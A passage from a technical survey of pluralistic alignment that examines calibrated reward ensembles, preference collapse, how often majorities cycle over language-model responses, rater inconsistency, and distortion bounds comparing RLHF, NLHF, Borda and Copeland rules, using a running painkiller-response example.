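The film results show a clear tradeoff between proportionality and popularity, but the language-model results are less convincing. For colours, the worst-served group got only 9% of its proper share, and for expertise the method barely differed from DPO. In the expertise and style tests, GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the trained model's answers, so these results do not show whether real groups of people would feel represented.

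### Several rewards instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward with a weighted ensemble. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the rewards that favour $a$ equals the share of raters who do:

$$\sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(a)>r_j(b)\big]=P(a\succ b).$$

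In the painkiller example, three rewards that follow the rankings of groups A, B and C, with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, reproduce the whole preference matrix. Each reward ranks the responses consistently, and the cycle appears only when the three rankings are combined by weighted majority vote. Developers then train a separate policy on each reward.

An approximately calibrated ensemble can be small even if there are millions of raters. If developers picked $k$ raters at random and included a reward function for each, the expected squared error for any pair of responses would be at most $1/(4k)$. Some ensemble of 25 reward functions therefore has an average squared error of 0.01 or less. Finding an exactly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with a known preference matrix. Halpern and colleagues instead train one reward function on the vote shares, train each further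 one on the remaining error, and adjust the weights after each step.

They trained ensembles of up to eight rewards on four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. Two to four rewards were enough to beat the best possible score for any single reward that predicts a definite winner in each comparison. This benchmark is lenient because a Bradley–Terry reward predicts shares rather than definite winners, and a fairer comparison would include such graded predictions. In the painkiller example, the benchmark's average squared error cannot fall below 0.115, while the ordinary fitted reward has an error of 0.028. The rewards in each ensemble ranked new responses differently, but the experiments did not include training a policy on each one.

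Pairwise calibration does not guarantee proportional output. When raters split evenly on every pair among a, b and c, one calibrated ensemble never ranks b first, while another ranks it first half the time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and say that capturing first choices would require richer data, such as rankings.

### Preference collapse

Even a reward that represents raters accurately may not produce proportional output after training. Suppose the reward for each painkiller response is the logarithm of its share of first places. If the responses start out equally likely, training with β = 1 gives the desired 40%, 35% and 25%, but β = 10 gives 79%, 21% and under 1%.

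The base model can also distort the split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that at β = 1 the trained model's odds between two responses are the raters' odds multiplied by the base model's. If 60% of raters prefer the first response, but the base model gives it 1% of the time and the second 99%, the trained model gives the first 1.5% of the time. They call the extreme case, in which a minority view almost disappears, preference collapse. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues also use the term for the narrowing that strong optimisation causes.

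Imbalances of this size seem to be common. When the 2024 study sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the base model often gave one response a much higher probability than the other, while the reward model's predictions were more even. Differences in length may explain this, because a response's probability tends to fall exponentially with its length.

The study's remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that probabilities depend only on the reward. Applying the bonus to every possible string would encourage meaningless text, so the practical version applies it only to responses to which the base model assigns reasonably high probability and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. The mismatch between the trained model and the reward model, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

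This improvement is partial. In the same Llama-2-7B comparison, agreement with the reward model increased, but average response length rose from 108 to 254 tokens and the study's measure of output diversity fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

Repeated training could narrow the output further. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models a developer and the public taking turns selecting outputs for the next round of training. If their favourites overlap, only the shared ones survive in the long run. Otherwise, the public can only choose among the developer's favourites. The model assumes that the system trains almost entirely on its own filtered output, so it describes a risk rather than current practice.

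### Responses that most people reject

Proportional sampling gives z a quarter of the time, although 75% of raters prefer y to z. It also does little for individual users. If users have the same preferences as raters, a user gets their favourite 34.5% of the time and their least favourite 33% of the time. Always giving y would be better, at 35% and 25%. The draw doesn't depend on who is asking, so a member of group A is as likely to get z as a member of group C.

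Defenders of proportionality can reply that sampling is only one way to use the groups' preferences. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, combining them into a consensus statement, or choosing the policy that best fits a preference the user has stated. If users of the painkiller model could say whether they wanted warnings or a full explanation, everyone could get the answer they prefer. Halpern and colleagues recommend random sampling mainly for creative work, where variety over many requests is valuable in itself. This reply is persuasive, but it supports proportionality in the range of answers a system offers rather than in single answers.

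### Safety and eligible responses

Variety is harder to defend when a response could hurt someone. If 5% of raters liked an answer that recommended a dangerous dose, a proportional model would give it to one user in 20. Majority rule would exclude it if everyone else preferred a safe alternative. Raters can reasonably differ about how much explanation they want, but whether a dose is safe doesn't depend on their votes.

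The natural reply is to decide which responses are eligible before dividing the output among them. The 2024 remedy for preference collapse is a mathematical precedent because it matches preferences within any chosen set of responses. But that set was chosen to exclude meaningless text, and a fluent but dangerous answer could easily qualify. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove reward functions that disagree with raters unusually often without losing much calibration. But that test averages over all comparisons, so a reward function that agrees with raters on most subjects but favours dangerous answers about medicines could pass it.

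Developers therefore need a separate safety standard, and pairwise comparisons cannot supply one, because a rater who considers both responses unsafe still has to choose one. This standard can affect the output more than the proportional rule does. Suppose developers require a caution level of at least 0.5 in the painkiller example. Response x is then ineligible, and group A's share goes to its second choice, y. The output becomes 75% y and 25% z, and the largest group never gets its favourite. Excluding x may be right for a medical question, but raters' shares did not determine that decision. For highly contested or sensitive subjects, Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a calibrated mixture. They also warn that frequent refusals make a model less useful and that apparently neutral answers can contain hidden bias.

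### Knowing who holds which view

Proportional methods also need better data than ordinary RLHF. Even those that don't identify raters need several judgments of each comparison to estimate vote shares reliably. The four datasets in the ensemble experiments averaged between 3.5 and 10 judgments per comparison. With four raters, a 60–40 split can appear at best as 50–50 or 75–25, so the method must average such errors over many comparisons.

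Asking each rater slightly more could help identify how common each type of rater is. According to the 2026 survey, two comparisons per rater are enough under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. Asking raters to pick the best of three responses can also reveal much more than pairwise choices.

These methods still represent the raters, who may differ from the model's users. Correcting for this requires estimating how common each view is among users. Demographic records are a poor substitute for this estimate, because people who match on every recorded characteristic can still disagree sharply.

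## How often majorities cycle over model responses

Copeland rewards and maximal lotteries both favour a Condorcet winner when there is one, but they differ sharply when there is none. The choice between them affects many of the model's answers if cycles among the leading responses are common, but developers can leave it unresolved if such cycles are rare. Researchers have tried to estimate how common cycles are by using probability theory and by counting them in data.

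### Probability results

Liu and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case that cycles are common, in a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*. They suppose that $m$ raters independently rank $n$ responses according to the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. A rater fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills each later place in the same way from the responses that remain. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, an assumption that social choice theorists call impartial culture.

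With at least three raters and weights that stay between fixed bounds, they prove that

$$P(\text{some majority cycle})\;\ge\;1-c_1e^{-c_2 n},$$

where the positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ may depend on the number of raters and the bounds. The chance of avoiding every cycle therefore shrinks at least exponentially as responses are added.

The chance of a Condorcet winner also goes to zero, but more slowly. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

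$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil},$$

where $\lceil m/2\rceil$ is half the number of raters, rounded up. For three raters this is one over the square root of $n$, and for five it is $n^{-2/3}$. For an even number it is $1/n$, because a tie is then enough to stop a response from winning. Robert May proved a weaker bound for equally likely rankings in 1971, and Lisa Sauermann found the exact rate for odd numbers of raters in 2022. Liu and colleagues extended it to unequal weights.

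These rates apply to very long lists. For three raters, the paper's explicit upper bound falls below 100% only at about $10^{30}$ responses, even with equal weights. For three equally weighted raters, however, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists is easy to calculate directly. Let $u_i$ be the chance that rater $i$ places a new rival above response $a$, and let $q$ be the chance that at most one of the three raters does. Response $a$ is the Condorcet winner if at most one rater places each of the $n-1$ rivals above it. Any of the $n$ responses could be the winner, so the probability that one exists is $n\,\mathbb{E}[q^{\,n-1}]$, averaged over $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

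| Responses | Chance of a Condorcet winner (three raters, random rankings) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 89% |
| 9 | 70% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

Even when three raters rank nine responses at random, there is usually a majority winner.

Liu and colleagues also ran simulations with three to six raters and 100 to 400 responses. One response had a weight up to 1.65 times that of the others. Over a million runs per setting, the chance that this response was the Condorcet winner fell at the predicted rate. The researchers did not count cycles in these simulations.

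### Small panels and large populations

Under the Luce model, a rater places response $i$ above response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. A large population that follows it has no majority cycle if the weights differ, because the majority prefers the response with the higher weight. The cycles in the theorem arise because a few raters rank a great many responses.

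The simulated favourite, with a weight of 1.65, has 62% support against every rival, so it would be the Condorcet winner in any large enough population. But when a panel of three compares it with hundreds of rivals, at least one rival will nearly always win two of the three votes by chance.

How much a cycle matters depends on whom the raters represent. A cycle among three raters is a real conflict if the model serves only those three people. If they stand in for millions of users, the cycle may be a sampling error, and recruiting more raters would be a better remedy than changing the voting rule.

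The assumption of bounded weights also limits the result. It means that the best response can be at most a fixed number of times as attractive as the worst, however many responses there are. That is plausible for poems or opinions, but less so for answers to a question with one correct answer. The independence assumption is less limiting, because the result on Condorcet winners still holds if some raters have arbitrary or coordinated rankings, provided that they make up less than half of the panel and their rankings are independent of everyone else's.

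For cycles to persist in a large population, raters must disagree in a more structured way, as the three groups in the painkiller example do. Liu and colleagues made a calculation that covers such disagreement over three responses, which can be ranked in six ways. They drew the share of raters holding each ranking at random, treating every combination of shares as equally likely, and about 6% of the combinations produced a cycle. This is the proportion of conceivable populations with cycles, but real populations may be concentrated among combinations where cycles are much more common or much rarer. McKelvey's theorem doesn't supply a frequency either, because it concerns every position in a continuous space, not a short list of responses.

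### Cycles that affect the output

A long list of responses can contain many cycles and still have a majority winner. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the responses fall into layers. Each layer is either a single response or a set of responses that form a cycle, and every response in a higher layer beats every response in a lower one. The top layer is the Smith set, and only a cycle there rules out a majority winner.

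The exponential result counts a cycle in any layer, so the slower result, on Condorcet winners, is the relevant one for choosing an output. Liu and colleagues conjecture that in long lists the top layer usually contains every response, which would make nearly all cycles relevant. But this conjecture also concerns a fixed panel and an unlimited list.

Labellers usually rank only a few responses, but the trained model can produce any number of them, which makes long lists relevant too. Many of the extra responses, though, will be slight variations on one another. If a paraphrase of the model's answer would beat it by 51 to 49, raters lose very little when the model gives the original. A cycle matters most when its responses differ in ways people care about, for example when one is a short answer without warnings and another is a long explanation.

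*Hidden Consensus* (2026) offers some evidence on how often a majority accepts more than one response. Three annotators assessed the responses to each of 107 prompts, and a response passed if at least two accepted it. More than one response passed for 79% of the prompts, exactly one for 20%, and none for the one remaining prompt. When several responses pass, a cycle among them is less serious, because a majority accepts whichever one the model gives. But two out of three is a low bar for a representative sample, and majority acceptance doesn't show that the minority's objections are mild.

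### How sampling alone produces cycles

Detecting a majority cycle requires several people to judge the same three or more responses, and most preference data does not meet this requirement. A dataset with two responses per prompt contains only one comparison for each prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. The InstructGPT labellers ranked lists of four to nine responses, which contain between 4 and 84 sets of three in which a cycle could occur, but a single labeller's ranking never contains one.

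Even then, the observed majorities may be wrong. Suppose that 60% of a population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other 40% ranks them c, b, a. Response a beats both others and b beats c, each by 60 to 40, so the population has no cycle. Now suppose that developers recruit a separate random panel for each pair. If each panel finds the true majority with probability $p$, the chance of an apparent cycle is

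$$p^2(1-p)+(1-p)^2p=p(1-p).$$

The first term covers the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The second covers the reverse.

| Raters per pair | Chance of finding the true majority | Chance of an apparent cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 24% |
| 5 | 68% | 22% |
| 25 | 85% | 13% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If an odd number of raters each judged all three pairs, no cycle would appear, because a majority would always hold one of the two opposing rankings. Developers who want to study cycles should therefore have each rater compare all the responses in a set.

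Small panels can also miss a real cycle. In the painkiller example, separate panels of five would find all three majorities only 47% of the time. If one panel of five ranked all three responses, the cycle would appear only when no group supplied more than two raters, which has a probability of 34%.

More data will not always correct these errors. Ma and colleagues point out that the estimated margins can be biased if developers fill in missing comparisons with an incorrect statistical model. When majorities are near 50%, even a small bias can create or remove a cycle.

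### Measured rates

Published rates of majority cycles among people ranking the same text responses are hard to find, and the closest measurements are for images. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare graphic designs made by four image generators. One panel of five judged overall preference and four aspects of style. Another judged overall preference and three aspects of how closely the image matched its description. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts. For each prompt, every designer on the panel compared all six pairs of images. The researchers converted each designer's answers into a ranking, then checked whether the majorities among the five rankings contained a cycle.

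They applied the same test to three existing datasets by repeatedly drawing four items and five raters. Sushi contains people's rankings of types of sushi, MovieLens contains film ratings, and HPSv2 contains rankings of AI-generated images.

| Data | Share of cases with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Designers, overall preference (both panels) | 15.0% |
| Designers, typography (the two panels) | 7.5% and 6.2% |
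| Designers, other five criteria | 8.7% to 15.0% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| MovieLens | 14.6% |
| HPSv2, four best image generators | 6.0% |
| Five raters choosing at random | 21.1% |

Across all nine criteria, 84 of the 720 prompts (12%) had a cycle. This count includes cycles among responses that all lose to a Condorcet winner. Among random raters, about a third of cycles are of this kind, so the share of prompts without a majority winner may be nearer 8%.

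If cycles come from trade-offs between several qualities, they should be more common for overall preference than for single criteria. The rate was 15.0% for overall preference and 10.7% for single criteria, a difference in the expected direction but small enough to be chance. One criterion, spatial accuracy, also had a rate of 15.0%.

Zhu and colleagues compared each rate with the 21.1% expected from random raters. Four of the nine were significantly lower at the 5% level, and two would remain significant after a standard correction for nine tests. They conclude that the designers share a weak common ordering with individual noise, and that the low rates rule out factions with conflicting tastes. The second conclusion is too strong, because if the designers fell into two camps with fixed rankings, one camp would have a majority on any panel of five and majorities would never cycle. Low rates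 are evidence against the kind of three-way conflict in the painkiller example, but not against polarisation.

The comparison also doesn't show how many of the 84 cycles are real. The designers split three to two on 47% of all pairs, so replacing one designer could have reversed many majorities. Researchers could separate real cycles from noise by estimating how many cycles the common ordering would produce by itself, or by checking whether the cycles persist as they add raters.

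Election data suggest that majorities often do not cycle. *BallotRank* (2026) examines 22,309 polls from a free online voting service and finds a Condorcet winner in 74% of them, compared with 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections. The number of voters need not explain the whole gap, because the online polls cover many kinds of group and lists of very different lengths, and ties may leave a small poll without a winner. But large groups choosing from a short list usually have a Condorcet winner. Council candidates also differ along familiar political lines, which may produce fewer cycles than when raters judge a chatbot's answers on several qualities.

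*Chatbot Arena* collects people's votes between answers from different language models. In a selection of models from this data, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds that GPT-4 beat every other model and was therefore the Condorcet winner, although the vote shares violated stricter conditions that are often assumed. The shares pool votes over many prompts, so majorities could cycle on some prompts even though GPT-4 won overall.

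Cycles are easy to find when the voters are criteria instead of people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares language models' results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, by treating measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters. It finds at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. However, the search had many chances to find one, because six measures can form 20 different panels of three, and each panel voted on every set of three models. The result confirms that conflicting criteria can produce cycles, but it gives little evidence of how often a typical comparison would have one.

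Other cyclic datasets are even less informative about frequency, because researchers built them for a different purpose. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a preference model on cycles drawn from UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The researchers looked for sets of responses whose order reversed from one criterion to the next, and collected four datasets of 216 to 363 cases. These are useful for checking whether a model can learn a cycle, but the researchers selected every case to contain one.

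A single AI judge can also produce a cycle by preferring a to b, b to c and c to a, but this reflects the judge's inconsistency rather than disagreement between people. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) measures the percentage of prompts on which a judge's comparisons contain a cycle and attributes such cycles mainly to random error. On that view, developers should repair the judge's cycles before training. Repairing a cycle between groups of people would discard a real disagreement, so developers need to know which kind they have.

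Community Alignment, a dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), may provide better evidence on text. For this dataset, 3,603 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked responses according to their own preferences, beginning with prompts that the researchers had set. Where enough people ranked the same responses, it should be possible to count cycles and then recount them with larger panels.

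### Whether annotations express settled preferences

A larger panel would not show that raters hold the preferences they report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should check whether raters hold these preferences before debating how to combine them. They draw on sixty years of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

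One classification divides annotations into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view. A constructed preference is a judgment formed on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so it may change with the wording. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task, such as a rater misreading it. A genuine preference should stay fairly stable over time and across equivalent questions.

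To see how common the first three are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 17% of 281 paired ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

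They then classified 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 a genuine preference that had not yet settled. These proportions cover only inconsistent answers, so they do not imply that most annotations are non-attitudes.

Errors from random answers average out in a large enough sample. If 30% of raters in the painkiller example answered at random, the majorities of 65%, 75% and 60% would fall to 60.5%, 67.5% and 57%, and the cycle would remain. Random answers cannot create a cycle in a large population, but they narrow the majorities, which makes false cycles more likely in small panels.

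Systematic habits are more troublesome. Suppose that among raters with real views, 60% prefer x to y, 75% prefer y to z and 55% prefer x to z, so there is no cycle. A fifth of all raters have no view. They always choose z when it appears, because it is the longest response, and choose at random between x and y. The recorded shares are then 58% for x over y and 60% for y over z, but only 44% for x over z. The habit of choosing longer answers has created a cycle in the data, and adding more raters would not remove it.

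Ghafouri and colleagues find signs of systematic error in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They add that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, so carelessness does not fully explain them.

It is less clear that the annotators left after filtering give a truer picture. Someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent and also gives the highest possible harm ratings, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from how people use the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether filtering improves the reward model. They also accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering the abstract questions in opinion surveys. A rater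 may give the same response 60 one day and 80 the next and still always prefer it to another.

Developers could estimate how often raters reverse their own choices by repeating a small share of the questions, with the responses in a different order or the prompt reworded. They could then simulate panels drawn from a population with no cycles, whose raters reverse their choices at that rate, and count the cycles that appear. Only an observed rate of cycles clearly above the simulated rate would be good evidence that the raters' preferences themselves conflict.

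## Majority support or average benefit

When raters' preferences conflict, developers need to decide what counts as a good outcome. Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries favour responses with majority support. Another aim is to maximise average utility, where utility measures how much a rater benefits from a response. The two aims can conflict even without a cycle, because a majority may gain slightly from a response that a minority strongly dislikes. When majorities do cycle, average utility still gives a ranking, because averages are numbers and can always be put in order.

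### Strength of preference in the painkiller example

Suppose each rater's loss from a response is the distance between that response and the rater's ideal point. Response x then has the lowest average loss. If the loss is the squared distance instead, response y has the lowest average loss.

| Loss | x | y | z | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2.34 | 2.40 | 2.66 | x |
| Squared distance | 7.35 | 6.25 | 8.41 | y |

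Squaring gives large distances more weight. Response x is 4.12 from group B, so squaring raises B's loss from x to 17, while group A's stays at 1. If the loss is distance raised to some power, y overtakes x when the power reaches about 1.2.

Every rater still prefers the nearer response, so the preference matrix is the same in both cases. Even z would have the lowest average loss under plain distance if each unit of distance mattered 2.5 times as much to group C as to the others. The comparisons are therefore consistent with any of the three responses being best on average.

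The classic argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. He proved that if individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses this theorem to justify average utility as the target of RLHF, but notes that Harsanyi's utilities describe preferences over gambles, while those in RLHF describe preferences over definite responses. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, including how much a unit of distance should count for group C.

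Supporters of majority rule can reply that nobody has a reliable way to set those weights. Counting each rater once avoids the problem and gives raters less reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel. But it also means that group B's slight preference for z over x counts as much as its strong preference for y over x.

### Why comparisons do not reveal average utility

So far, raters in the example have always chosen the nearer response. Vote shares can reflect strength of preference only when close choices are less consistent, and the usual way to model this is to assume that each rater follows their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing $a$ over $b$ with probability

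$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(a)-u(b))\big),$$

where $u$ is the rater's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\eta$ is the sharpness of comparisons (not the step size that $\eta$ stood for in self-play). If a rater would choose the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6.

This assumption removes the cycle from the painkiller example. Let utility be $1 - d/5$ or $1 - d^2/25$, where $d$ is the distance, and let $\eta$ be 4.6.

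| Utility falls with | Prefer x to y | Prefer y to z | Prefer x to z | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 53% | 57% | 56% | x |
| Squared distance | 49% | 58% | 54% | y |

In both cases, the Condorcet winner also has the highest average utility and ranks first under Borda's rule. Group B is nearly indifferent between x and z, so it now splits almost evenly on that pair. With plain distance, the cycle returns only when $\eta$ exceeds about 37, which would mean that raters reliably act on very small differences.

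The agreement is not guaranteed, because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. Suppose that 19% of raters assign a utility of 1 to response $a$ and 0 to response $b$, while the other 81% assign 0 to $a$ and 0.1 to $b$. With $\eta$ at 4.6, the first group chooses $a$ 99% of the time and the second group chooses it 39% of the time, so the overall vote splits evenly. Yet the average utility of $a$ is 0.19, more than twice $b$'s 0.08. The vote would also split evenly if the two responses swapped utilities or if every rater were indifferent.

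Halpern and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey that this problem arises whenever the chance of choosing a response is not a linear function of the utility gap. If it were linear, the average vote share would reveal the average gap. Adding more raters cannot solve the problem, because the shares in the example are already exact.

Assuming that all raters have the same $\eta$ is also unsafe. A careful rater with mild preferences and a careless rater with strong ones can make identical choices, so the method would overstate the strength of the careful rater's preferences relative to the careless rater's.

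### Measuring the worst-case loss

Even if developers can't identify the best response, they may be able to guarantee a reasonably good one. Social choice theorists measure this with distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best attainable average utility and the average utility that a rule delivers. Writing $W(\pi)$ for the average utility of a policy, the distortion of a rule that produces $\pi$ is

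$$\sup\;\frac{\max_{\pi'} W(\pi')}{W(\pi)},$$

where the supremum covers all populations of raters. A distortion of 2 guarantees at least half the attainable average.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied this measure to RLHF and its rivals, assuming that raters follow individual Bradley–Terry models with the same sharpness. Their main quantity is

$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

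which is 1.08 when $\eta$ is 1, 2.34 when it is 4.6 and 5.00 when it is 10. For large $\eta$ it is close to $\eta/2$. They prove that NLHF, which trains toward a maximal lottery, has a distortion of exactly $D(\eta)$ when there are enough data.

The upper bound follows from two straight lines. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is $\eta/4$, and it rises by $\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12$ in total as the utility gap goes from 0 to 1. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, this implies

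$$\sigma\big(\eta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,u-\big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,v.$$

Now let $u$ be a rater's utility from the maximal lottery's response and $v$ their utility from the best policy's response. The lottery wins at least half of these comparisons on average, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. The average of the right-hand side must be too:

$$0\;\le\;\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,W(\text{lottery})-\big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,W(\text{best}).$$

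Rearranging gives a ratio of at most $(\eta/4)/(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)$, which equals $D(\eta)$.

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee anything better if each rater makes only one comparison. Their proof extends the 19–81 example to a long list of responses. A small minority gives one special response a utility of 1, and everyone else slightly prefers every other response to it. Every pair splits 50–50, so the data don't show which response is special, and a guess will usually be wrong. When raters make several comparisons, the same limit holds for any rule that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries are two such rules.

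RLHF without a KL penalty does worse because it always gives the Borda winner, whose worst-case distortion lies between about $\eta$ and $D(\eta)^2$. The square appears because the proof uses the inequality above twice, first to show that the Borda winner is nearly as good as a typical response in the comparison data, and then to show that the best response can't be far ahead of both. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the gap between RLHF and maximising average utility in terms of the training data. At the RLHF solution, giving a source of comparisons slightly more weight can change average utility, but these effects cancel out across all sources. Maximising average utility would require each effect to be zero.

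These ratios depend on where the utility scale has its zero. In the painkiller example, with the utilities used above, the worst of the three responses has about 88% of the best average utility. If utility reached zero at a distance of 4.12 instead of 5, the figure under plain distance would be 82%, although the responses themselves would be no better or worse. Both figures are far above the 43% that a distortion of 2.34 guarantees, so a worst-case bound is a poor guide to a typical prompt.

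### When the data do not match the base model

RLHF's bound assumes that developers draw the two responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution, and that nothing limits how far training can move the policy. When a KL limit keeps the policy close to the base model, the fair benchmark is the best policy within that limit. Regardless of how developers sample the pairs, NLHF's guarantee still holds against this benchmark, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$. DPO has the same problem because it is equivalent to RLHF in this setting.

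Gölz and colleagues show this with three responses, a, b and c. In their construction with $\eta$ at 4.6, a minority of 4% of raters give b a utility of 1 and the others 0. The majority give c a utility of 1, a about 0.22 and b 0. Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve c, which usually beats both a and b. Response b wins 4.9% of its comparisons with c because of the minority, while a wins 4.6%. The fitted reward therefore ranks b above a, although 70% of raters would choose a over b if asked directly.

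This would do no harm if the model could give c. But suppose the base model almost never gives c and gives a and b about equally often. A modest KL limit then lets training choose freely between a and b but keeps c rare. RLHF chooses b, with an average utility of 0.04, over a, with 0.21. The average utility of a is about 5 times that of b here, and about 500 times when $\eta$ is 10. If developers also sample the two responses in a correlated way, so that some pairs are much more common than under independent sampling, no function of $\eta$ bounds the distortion.

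In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) are much more favourable, calling RLHF a "decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and their results are compatible. The later paper considers RLHF with clipped rewards, where developers cap extreme values, and measures how much the comparison data differ from the base model's output. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the two. For example, if no response is more than 100 times as common in one as in the other, $B$ is 4.6. In a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is of order $\eta B$, apart from logarithmic factors.

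When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order $\eta$, the best possible up to a constant factor. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open. The exponential loss in their example arises because c dominates the data but rarely appears in the base model's output.

Developers can therefore reduce the risk by collecting comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train, because reusing comparisons of other models' responses makes a mismatch more likely. But a result stated only up to a constant factor doesn't show how RLHF compares with NLHF at a realistic value such as 4.6, where a factor of two or three would matter.

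### Bounds for Copeland, Borda and random dictatorship

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, extend the analysis to more voting rules. In their model, many voters each rank all the options according to the Luce model, with weights that depend on the voter's utilities. There is no base model or KL limit. They prove that Copeland's rule and Borda's rule both have a distortion of at most $2D(\eta)$, however many options there are. For large $\eta$, this is much tighter than the earlier squared bound for Borda's rule, but the squared bound is tighter when $\eta$ is below about 3.8.

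The proof for Copeland's rule uses the fact that a Copeland winner either beats the best option or beats another option that does. Each step could lose a factor of $D(\eta)$, which would give the square again, but a closer analysis shows that the two losses add instead of multiplying. Alipour and Goyal also show that the distortion of Copeland's rule can come arbitrarily close to $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, because the rule ignores the size of each majority.

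Part of the maximal lottery's advantage comes from randomizing. When $\eta$ is large, any rule that picks a single winner without randomizing and uses only pairwise margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about $\tfrac58\eta$, compared with $\tfrac12\eta$ for the lottery.

Random dictatorship, which gives each group's favourite response in proportion to the group's size, does far worse. Suppose there are 19 equal groups. Each values its own favourite at 1 and the other groups' favourites at 0, and everyone values a twentieth response at 0.9. If raters nearly always name their favourite, random dictatorship yields an average utility of about 0.05, compared with 0.9 from always giving the twentieth response. In general, the distortion can be almost as large as the number of responses.

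| Rule | Worst-case distortion | At η = 4.6 | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery (NLHF) | $D(\eta)$ | 2.34 | Any sampling of pairs; with a KL limit, compared with policies equally close to the base model |
| Borda (RLHF without a KL limit) | At most $2D(\eta)$ or $D(\eta)^2$, whichever is smaller | At most 4.69 | All pairs count equally |
| Copeland | At most $2D(\eta)$ | At most 4.69 | Large electorate, no KL limit |
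| Random dictatorship | Almost the number of responses | – | Many groups with different favourites and a shared second choice |
| RLHF with a KL limit | Exponential in η | At least about 5 | Data very unlike the base model's output |
| RLHF with clipped rewards | Order of η | Not known | Data matching the base model's output |

These bounds all depend on inconsistencies in raters' choices, which reveal how strongly the raters feel. As $\eta$ grows, choices become more reliable, the information about strength disappears and the guarantees weaken. In the classical model, where voters always rank options correctly, Borda's and Copeland's rules have no finite bound. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) bounds the loss in another way, by assuming that each voter's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. The bounds then depend on the number of features instead of the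 number of responses, so adding duplicate responses doesn't weaken them.

### When the average position is nearly safe from majorities

Majority support and average benefit conflict less when ideal points are spread smoothly around a centre. If loss is squared distance, the mean ideal point, which is (1.4, 0.75) in the painkiller example, has the lowest average loss. The average loss of any other position is higher by its squared distance from the mean, so y had the lowest loss of the three responses because it was nearest to the mean.

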